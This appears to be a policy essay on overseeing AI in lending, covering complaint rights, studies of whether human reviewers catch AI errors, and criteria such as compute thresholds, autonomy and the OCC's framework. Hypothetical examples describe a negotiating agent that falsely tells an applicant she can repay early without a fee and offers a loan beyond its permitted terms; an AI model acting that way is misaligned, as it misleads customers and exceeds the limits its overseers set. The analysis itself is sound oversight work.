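Critics can object that individual rights do little about systematic errors. Suppose the credit bureau's faulty feed causes the lender to refuse 1,000 people who should have got loans. If 50 of them complain and a reviewer upholds 40 complaints, 960 people still have no loan. Those who complain probably have more time and confidence than those who don't. Robodebt similarly continued for years while a tribunal corrected debts one at a time.

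Some people who get a wrong decision have no error in their files to complain about. If a lender's model overstates the risk of employees and understates that of the self-employed, an employee whom the lender wrongly refuses can't discover the model's error from her own data, and a reviewer who reads only her file can't either. Someone whom the lender wrongly approves has no reason to object until she is in debt.

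Colorado's new AI law makes this objection more pressing. The state's 2024 law would have given companies a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops that duty. EPIC, an American privacy group, adds in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many industries are exempt and that only the Attorney General can enforce the law. Residents will have a right to correct their data, but they won't be able to sue a company that ignores their requests.

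Defenders of individual rights can reply that organisations often learn of systematic errors from complaints. If all 40 successful complaints involve the same credit bureau, the lender has good reason to search every refusal for duplicates. Regulators can also look beyond one file. The woman whom Dun & Bradstreet assessed had no automatic right to see other people's scores, but the company may have to show them to a court, which can check whether the company treated her consistently.

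In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. The Court added that a national law authorising automated decisions must require appropriate statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. These requirements also protect people who never learn that something went wrong.

The reply works only if somebody has a duty to act on the pattern. Correcting individual files won't fix a threshold that was set without counting the harm refusals do to applicants, so the person who approved the cost figures has to defend them to someone who can change them. When complaints do reveal a fault, the lender can require its staff to look for everyone else affected as soon as a reviewer upholds one complaint. In the example, the other 960 applicants would then receive an offer without having to ask.

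## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

An applicant can complain about a wrong answer only after receiving it, so many rules rely on a person to stop it earlier. These rules assume that someone who sees an output can correct it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made by software alone, 14 require that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that the policymakers behind these documents rarely cite evidence that human oversight achieves its aims.

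### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the software recommends refusing the applicant because her missed payment was recorded twice. To correct this error, a loan officer needs information the model lacks, such as a bank statement showing only one missed payment, enough time to read it, and the authority to overrule the software. The officer also has to tell this bad recommendation from the many good ones, because overriding good recommendations creates new errors.

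How well she has to tell them apart depends on how good the software is. Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong ones that she overrides, and $f$ the share of right ones that she overrides. If the answer is always yes or no, the share of wrong answers after her review is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

This is lower than $e$ only if

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

The more accurate the software is, the harder it is for an officer to reduce errors by reviewing its recommendations. If the software gets 20 of 1,000 applications wrong, there are 49 right recommendations for every wrong one, so she must be more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. An officer who catches half of the wrong ones but also overrides 2% of the right ones stops 10 errors and adds about 20, so applicants get about 30 wrong answers instead of 20. If the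 software got 200 wrong, the same officer would stop 100 errors and add 16.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A reviewer who adds more errors than she stops may still be worth having if the ones she stops are much worse.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice, often because they have seen the machine make a mistake. Automation bias lowers $c$, and algorithm aversion raises $f$.

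*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with simulated suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%.

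These figures don't show how often radiologists would miss errors in a real hospital, where a tool might be wrong much less often. But clinicians also miss errors outside such experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of software that reads heart recordings, in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and in 10%, this led to unnecessary drugs.

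Reviewers of language-model answers make both kinds of mistake. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors with CORA, a system built on the model Llama-4 Scout. CORA searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with citations. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, saw CORA's answer to each, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

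Doctors gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right at first and CORA was wrong. They failed to adopt the right answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they were wrong at first and CORA was right. These doctors therefore lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. CORA alone seems to have been right about 88% of the time, judging by the 192 questions for which three doctors rated the citations. On average, the doctors would probably have done better by always accepting its answer.

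Citations seemed to make bad advice more persuasive. Doctors kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. These numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether the citations supported the answer, so those already convinced by CORA's answer may have been more likely to see support.

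An earlier trial is a clearer example of good advice going unused. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, some of the 50 doctors in the trial could use a language model, GPT-4, while the rest had only conventional resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some of the doctors may have dismissed good answers, and others may have asked poor questions.

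### Call screeners who caught wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a real workplace, the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county began showing hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20. A statistical model calculated the score from county records to predict whether a child would be removed from home or be the subject of another call. The staff decided which calls to investigate. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and the staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

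A glitch then fed the model some wrong inputs, such as zeros where a family had a history, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and studied 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction. Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those mislabelled as mandatory.

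They were better at noticing when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

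The staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear difference for overestimated risks, except among the highest scores. Even in that group, staff investigated most of the cases with a mistaken label, although some may have deserved investigation for other reasons.

The hotline staff were well placed to catch errors because they had heard the call, could open the county's records and had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. The error was also visible in the data, much like the duplicated missed payment in the loan example. They would have had more trouble noticing if the model had given too much weight to a correct fact. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

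### People with AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in use (b), where an officer confirms a recommendation.

The differences here are in Hedges' $g$, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone ($g = -0.23$). A lender deciding whether to give its loan officers a model needs the first comparison. If the model already outperforms the officers, the second comparison shows whether their review improves on the model's results.

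The average conceals a large split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$). When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse ($g = -0.54$). One set of experiments used the same design and equally accurate AI for two of its tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
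| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. For example, someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Again, people with AI beat people alone ($g = 0.53$) but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone ($g = -0.35$). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experimenters hadn't tested the AI alone. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, mistakes by the agents are unlikely to explain the pattern, because it appeared in two almost separate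 sets of studies.

Both analyses probably make the combination of people and AI look slightly worse than it is. They compare it with whichever did better alone, and in a small experiment one may do better partly by luck, which sets the standard too high. This bias is unlikely to explain a gap as large as $-0.54$.

### Reviewing discriminatory recommendations

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory AI recommendations. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people add up numbers and play a game in which a borrower chooses how much of a loan to return. They then trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict how people would perform. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, which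 a "fair" version left out.

Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from one of these versions or without AI. The researchers told them that relying on the generic version might lead them to discriminate. Those with AI followed advice from the fair and generic versions equally often. Even when the grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time.

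This low rate didn't protect the applicants. The professionals favoured women without AI, showed no gender gap with the fair version, and disadvantaged women with the generic version. Advice that people often reject can still change who gets a job or a loan if it changes the decision in enough close cases.

Gaudeul and colleagues see algorithm aversion here, since most participants would have earned more by always following either version. But the participants' pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed, not on fairness. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The experiment therefore doesn't show what officers would do if their employer rewarded them for preventing discrimination, but its results should concern a lender that rewards them only for profitable loans. The Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab (2025)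 concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

### Why the results differ

The type of task explains part of the disagreement. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a right answer, and algorithm aversion in predictions of what people will do. This pattern fits the radiologists who followed bad advice on mammograms and the bankers who ignored good forecasts of repayment. A loan officer does both kinds of work, since she checks the facts in a file and judges whether the applicant will repay.

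In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined the effect of time pressure on medical experts, who judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. Under time pressure, the experts were no more likely to abandon a correct judgement for wrong AI advice, but their errors were larger.

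Policymakers often hope that explanations will help reviewers, and the evidence for this is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. In 2026 they found that people improved more when the AI gave explanations, though the experiments may have differed in other ways too. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research that may reconcile these results. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task alone, but they can increase it otherwise. For example, the officer can spot the duplicate in seconds if the lender shows both entries for the same missed payment beside the score, while a chart of the model's weights gives her more to read without helping her find it.

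Some differences between studies come only from how researchers count. In the tumour study, experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. Chanda and colleagues' doctors did so in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2%, but those 17 were 35% of the cases where the doctor was right and the AI was wrong. A lender that reads the 7% as the chance that an officer will accept a bad recommendation could badly underestimate that chance, because most of the 560 assessments may have involved good advice or an expert who was already wrong.

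Reviewers may also behave differently at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors did little copying, but not that they weighed the chatbot's assessments carefully, because their notes would look the same if they had ignored it.

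### Which remedies have evidence

The lender could have officers record their own answer before they see the recommendation. Green and *Trusting the Tool* both cite experiments in which this helped. However, the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first and still gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. The order may also matter less in some tasks. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a trial that year found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

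Judging first also takes time, since the officer has to assess every file herself. The lender could require it for only a random tenth of files and record her first and final answers. Comparing them would show whether the software was correcting her mistakes or causing new ones.

The lender can measure $c$ directly by planting known errors among the recommendations. The mammogram experiment shows how much this can reveal, but not that planted errors keep reviewers alert at work. If an officer catches 24 of 30 planted errors, her true rate could be from about 60% to 90%. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, an officer who catches 80% of errors helps only if she overrides fewer than 1.6% of the good recommendations. To check how often she does, the lender would need hundreds of good recommendations. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, and the lender has to remove them before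 an answer goes out.

Sending officers only the uncertain cases gives them more time for each, but it helps only if they judge those cases better than the model does. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a medical system that divided cases between doctors and software and was more accurate than either alone. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, splitting the work between people and AI was associated with better results, although that doesn't prove the split caused them. Officers who see only scores near the threshold will also miss the model's confident mistakes, such as the refusal of the applicant who scored 13% because of the duplicated payment.

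Override rates are easy to collect but can mislead. Some regulators treat a reviewer who almost never disagrees with the AI as a sign that the decision is really automated. Green objects that people's overrides are often harmful, so demanding more of them can lead to more errors. He cites evidence that American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

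The lender should therefore check what happened after each override. But it sees outcomes only for the people it approves, so it could tell when an officer was wrong to override a refusal, but not when a stricter colleague was wrong to refuse someone. To compare the officers fairly, the lender could have a second officer review a sample of the refusals without seeing the first officer's decision.

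### Whether oversight should have to prove itself first

Green argues that weak review can itself do harm. Policymakers accept a flawed tool because a person will check it, and when the tool fails, its buyers and sellers can blame that person. In one of his examples, Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but he holds the people who chose the system more responsible.

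His claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. The Allegheny staff caught many wrong scores, and the pooled experiments show that people improve on AI when they are better at the task than the AI. But his argument about blame doesn't depend on that claim, because a manager who buys a bad system should answer for it even if the reviewers catch most of its mistakes.

Green proposes that a government agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it for important decisions. The agency would have to show that the use is acceptable in principle, that the algorithm is trustworthy, and that it suits the decision, which may need human discretion. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence from experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that people can oversee it and that decisions improve. The public or an elected body would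 then have to approve the plan. Walter (2023) similarly recommends relying on human overseers only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand.

Critics can object that this would block tools that are flawed but better than current practice. Suppose officers working alone get 60 of 1,000 applications wrong, the software alone gets 20 wrong, and officers reviewing the software get 30 wrong. The officers fail as overseers because they add more errors than they stop. But if the lender therefore had to give up the software, it would return to 60 errors.

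Green's partial answer is to let the algorithm decide mostly or entirely by itself where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, which in this example means 20 errors. He also notes that an agency that rejects a tool can still improve its work in other ways. But where a decision needs a lot of discretion, he would by default have people decide alone, and a tool that halves their errors could still fail his test because they can't reliably spot its mistakes.

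Tests before adoption can also mislead. The Allegheny staff might have caught fewer errors in a laboratory than they did at work, because they wouldn't have heard a real caller or had a child's safety depend on their decision. An agency could instead start with a small pilot, compare the new arrangement with the old one, and plant errors to test its reviewers.

It would be better to separate the two things that Green asks an agency to prove. Evidence that errors fall from 60 to 30 is a good reason to use the software. It doesn't justify telling a regulator that the lender's officers catch the software's mistakes, since in this example the officers make the results worse. The lender would have to retrain the officers, give them better information or let them review fewer cases, and then test them again before counting them as a safeguard.

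## What should determine how much oversight a system gets

Retraining and retesting officers takes time and money, so a lender can't do it for all the software it runs. It has to decide which systems deserve the effort, and regulators have to decide when to require it. Both could base the decision on the technique a system uses, the scale of its model, its autonomy, the type of its output, or the consequences of using it.

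### Technique

The argument for basing oversight on technique is that technique largely determines how a system fails and how a tester can detect the failure. Testing the age rule requires a specification, testing the default score requires loan records, and testing a language model requires many repeated runs. Oversight requirements that ignored technique could call for tests that make no sense for the system.

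SR 26-2, the American guidance on bank models, excludes generative and agentic AI based on their technique. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, objects that this leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. A rule that applied only to advanced techniques would also have missed Robodebt, whose logic was a single average.

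In comments to the US government, the American Bankers Association, which lobbies for banks, asked that examiners look at models' inputs, outputs and outcomes instead of details such as a language model's code, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers policy recommendations for proposed AI 'action plan'* (2025). That is sensible for a neural network but poor advice for simple software, because an examiner can find the fault in a one-line rule by reading it, without waiting years for outcomes.

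### The scale of the model

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. The model's provider then has to test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attackers.

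California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

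$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text takes about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. With 100 billion parameters and the same text, it takes $9 \times 10^{24}$ and falls below both.

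A developer can estimate how much computing a model's training will take before it starts, when nobody yet knows what customers will use the model for. This matters because criminals can exploit some abilities, such as finding security flaws in software, whatever purpose the developer had in mind. Thresholds based on training compute also exempt most small companies, because few can afford that much computing.

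The main objection is that capability no longer follows training compute closely. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. If the training needed halved every year, an ability that took $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations would take $10^{25}$ three years later. A slightly more efficient model would then escape the EU's presumption without being any less dangerous. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which takes far less compute than training the large one did.

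A model can also do better because people let it work longer on each request. Suppose a model finds a particular security flaw in 10% of attempts. With 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

None of those attempts counts as training, so the model stays on the same side of the threshold.

EU lawmakers allowed for some of the weaknesses of a compute threshold. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one, or change the threshold. With those corrections, compute is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first.

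The amount of computation used to train a model is a bad way to decide how closely a lender should supervise its own software. Fitting a four-parameter score that predicts loan defaults to 20,000 loans takes about half a billion operations, even with a thousand passes through the data. A laptop can do that in about a second, and the lender can then use the score to refuse thousands of people.

### Autonomy and type of output

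Autonomy should affect how much oversight a system gets because, when a system acts without waiting for a person, nobody has the chance to stop an error before it takes effect. Article 22 of the GDPR uses autonomy as a criterion, since it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, suggested a more gradual approach. He compared AI in banks to electronic trading, saying that people first use both as a source of information, then as a co-pilot, and finally as an agent (*Hsu*, ABA Banking Journal, 2024). He wanted banks to have effective controls between phases. A lender could follow this advice by moving from use (a), which only shows the score, to (b), which recommends an answer, and then to (c) only after testing a way to stop wrong refusals before they go out.

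More autonomy doesn't always call for more supervision. Suppose fraud software blocks a suspicious payment at 3 a.m. and asks the customer to confirm it in the morning. If the software had to wait for an employee, the money would be gone. The customer can lift the block with one call, so the software needs less supervision than a model whose score a loan officer reads before refusing someone a mortgage, even though the score does nothing by itself.

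The type of output helps determine what form oversight should take. People can compare a prediction with what happened, check a text for false statements, and appeal against a decision. Article 50 of the AI Act, for example, requires companies whose systems generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial.

That mark wouldn't help an applicant if the negotiating agent wrongly told her she could repay early without a fee. She already knows she is talking to a machine, and she would lose money because the statement is false. If the lender reserved its strictest checks for "decisions", it would miss this message. It would also waste effort on its spam filter, which makes thousands of decisions a day that hardly anyone would want to appeal.

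### Consequences and the EU's high-risk list

Since the purpose of oversight is to reduce harm, the most direct criterion is how much harm a use could do. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses is the best-known rule of this kind. It names particular uses in eight areas:

- biometrics, such as recognising faces
- critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water
- education and training
- employment
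- essential services, including credit, public benefits and health insurance
- policing
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift.

Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the list, so all four uses of the loan model count as high-risk, including the one that only displays a number. The Act has an exception for systems that don't significantly influence a decision, such as software that sorts incoming documents. The lender couldn't claim this exception for the default score, because it never covers systems that profile people.

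A list of uses is only a rough measure of consequences. The entry on credit leaves out software that detects financial fraud, yet a wrongly frozen account can stop someone from paying the rent. The lender also can't learn from the list how much work a check will take, since that depends on the technique.

A more serious objection is that a general-purpose model has no single use. The language model inside the negotiating agent can also write birthday poems, explain fractions to a child or draft a dismissal letter. Nearly every such model would be high-risk if regulators classified it by its most dangerous possible use, but hardly any would be if they went by its most common use.

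The EU regulates the model and the system separately. A language model's developer has duties that depend partly on compute, while the high-risk rules apply to systems according to their intended purpose. If a lender uses a general chatbot to assess borrowers, the lender becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties.

Classifying a system by its use works when a company chooses that use deliberately, but less well when a loan officer pastes an applicant's file into a chatbot and asks whether the applicant looks reliable. The lender didn't plan for that use, so nobody has classified or tested it.

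### The OCC's framework for banks

American bank supervisors have recently tried to judge consequences case by case. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, 4 November 2026) introduces a framework for bank examiners. "Super intelligence", or SI, is now the US government's term for AI. The OCC says that it prepared the framework using AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

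The timing reflects a change in how banks may use AI. According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, the OCC had found that banks used generative and agentic AI mainly to improve productivity and customer experience, but might extend it to material financial decisions.

The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls "could increase with the potential consequences of an SI agent's failure or misuse". Examiners may classify a use by its consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency" (roughly, how much power to act the bank has handed over), rather than by technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

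Suppose, for example, that a bank sets one rule: pay every supplier's invoice below €500 as soon as it arrives. A fraudster sends 2,000 fake invoices for €499 each, and by morning the bank has paid out €998,000. The bank's most advanced drafting model might invent a paragraph in a memo that same night, but an employee can still delete it.

Drafting can still cause harm. *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that coding assistants can affect customer accounts or the systems a bank runs on. Their risk depends on what data they can reach and change.

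Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the factors examiners may consider. Besides consequences and autonomy, they include whether the bank can reverse an action, how sensitive the data are, whether anyone can explain the output, and whether the bank built the system or relies on another company for it. The framework sorts uses into four illustrative tiers. The lowest covers tools that people fully control and that involve no sensitive data. The highest, Tier 1, covers partly or fully autonomous uses with a large effect on consumers or finances.

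Two of the examples closely match the loan model. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC puts "real-time credit decisioning" in Tier 1 and "SI-assisted underwriting", in which AI helps staff assess a borrower, in Tier 2. The framework also covers the false promise about early repayment, because it treats invented statements about fees and rates as a compliance risk. After a failure, a bank may look for everyone affected instead of waiting for customers to complain.

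Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which a bank can define an agent's permissions in testable terms. Examiners may then treat anything outside those terms as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. For example, if the lender's agent may only discuss the amount an applicant asks for, its offer of €20,000 is a failure even if she repays the loan in full.

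The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. According to Crowell & Moring, an examiner can't issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that a bank fix a problem, solely because the bank departs from the framework. Mayer Brown notes that most of the text describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

Law firms still advise banks to study the framework, because it previews what examiners are likely to ask. A bank may spend money preparing for those questions even though the framework officially requires nothing of it, and a bank that ignores the framework can be sanctioned only for breaking some other rule. One advantage of the loose wording is that the OCC can revise it quickly as agents change.

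The framework also still sorts models partly by technique. In a footnote, the OCC refers models that are neither generative nor agentic to the April guidance and calls the new framework "more applicable" to the rest. Use (c) is real-time credit decisioning, which is among the framework's Tier 1 examples, but it runs on a four-parameter formula. The footnote would therefore refer an American bank that adopted it to the April guidance, which covers validating the score in much more detail than stopping a wrong refusal.

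A more serious weakness is that the classification is partly circular. If a bank reports that a person approves every action, an examiner may put the use in a lower tier, which justifies less checking of whether that person catches errors. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* reports that the OCC warns against nominal approval and wants reviewers to have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to stop an action. The warning helps, but a reviewer can have all four and still miss most errors. An examiner could avoid this by first classifying the use as if nobody reviewed it, then giving the bank credit for its reviewers only if tests show that they catch mistakes.

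### The four uses under each criterion

The table shows what each criterion would require of the invented lender if it were the only one.

| Criterion | (a) Shows "8%" | (b) Recommends and waits | (c) Applies the threshold and answers | (d) Negotiates and pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Test the score on past loans | Same as (a) | Same as (a) | Also repeat each test conversation many times |
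| Scale | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps duties for the language model's developer, but none for the lender |
| Autonomy | Very little | A little, mainly checks that officers read the file | Monitoring, a delay before answers go out and a way to stop them | Fixed limits, hand-over conditions and logs |
| Type of output | Compare predictions with defaults | Check how officers use the recommendation | Give reasons and an appeal | Give reasons and an appeal, and check messages for false statements |
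| Consequences | A lot, because she may lose the loan | Same as (a) | Same as (a) | The most, because she may also end up with a larger debt |

The sharpest conflict is over use (a). It needs almost no oversight if judged by autonomy, because an officer makes every decision, but a lot if judged by consequences. If the credit bureau's feed recorded every missed payment twice, officers who trusted the score could do nearly as much damage as the software in (c).

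The two criteria are compatible if the lender uses consequences to decide how much effort (a) deserves and autonomy to decide where that effort goes. In (a), the lender should spend the money on accurate scores and on giving officers the credit file and enough time to read it. In (c), no officer sees the file, so the lender should spend more on automatic checks for duplicates, a delay before refusals go out, and appeals.

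Going by the OCC's examples, (a) and (b) would probably belong in Tier 2, and (c) in Tier 1. Separating them this way assumes that officers improve the answers. If the officers in (b) catch none of the software's errors, (b) belongs in Tier 1 too.

Use (d) would also fall in Tier 1, because PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) places payment bots that act on their own in the top tier. The tiers therefore don't separate (c) from (d), although the agent in (d) can do much more. Fixed limits on the amount and the terms would bring the worst outcome in (d) closer to the worst in (c).

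Setting oversight by scale produces the oddest results. The developer of the language model behind the agent is below the EU's threshold if training took $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations and above it if training took $1.1 \times 10^{25}$. The applicant would see no difference, and the lender would have the same work to do.

### Combining the criteria

Relying on one criterion is dangerous because it puts very different things under the same label. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives an example from finance. In the early 2000s, regulators and investors treated everything with the top credit rating, AAA, as low risk. The rating covered both ordinary company bonds and complex products that banks had built from the riskier parts of other mortgage investments. Labels such as "high-risk AI" or "human-approved" can hide differences in the same way.

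The technique a system uses should still help determine its oversight, even though it is a poor measure of danger. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports the OCC's concern that validating a system at one point in time may not be enough if its outputs vary or its behaviour changes when a supplier updates the model. A lender might therefore need to test one system every week and another once a year, even if both could do equal harm.

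The drawback of using six factors is complexity. With three levels for each, there are $3^6 = 729$ possible combinations, and two examiners may easily rate the same system differently. Every factor also gives a company another way to argue for a lower rating. With a compute threshold, the developer and the inspector can at least check the same number.

Adding up points makes the result look more exact without solving the problem. Suppose a bank gives each use 1 to 3 points for consequences, irreversibility, autonomy, sensitive data, lack of explanation and dependence on outside suppliers. The rule that pays invoices gets 3 for each of the first three factors and 1 for each of the others, for a total of 12. A rented language model that summarises customers' complaints for staff gets the reverse and also totals 12, although only the invoice rule can lose a million euros overnight. The OCC was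 therefore wise not to prescribe a formula, even though this leaves more to each examiner's judgement.

A lender can limit the complexity by asking about harm first. It could estimate how much damage a system would do if no reviewer caught anything:

$$\text{daily harm} = \text{cases per day} \times \text{share wrong} \times \text{harm per error}$$

Use (c) handles 1,000 applications a day and gets 2% of them wrong. If each wrong answer does €1,000 of harm, the estimated harm is €20,000 a day. If a program sends 5,000 payment reminders, gets 1% of them wrong, and each mistake causes annoyance worth about 10 cents, the estimated harm is €5. The lender can give the reminders only a quick check. Only (c) needs the longer questions about technique, autonomy and type of output.

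The estimate will often be crude. Some harms can't sensibly be priced, and an average can hide a rare disaster, so the lender should also ask what the worst single failure could do. The invoice rule, for example, might cost almost nothing for years before the night of the 2,000 fake invoices. Someone other than the team that wants the system should make the estimate, because a system with a low estimate skips all the later steps.
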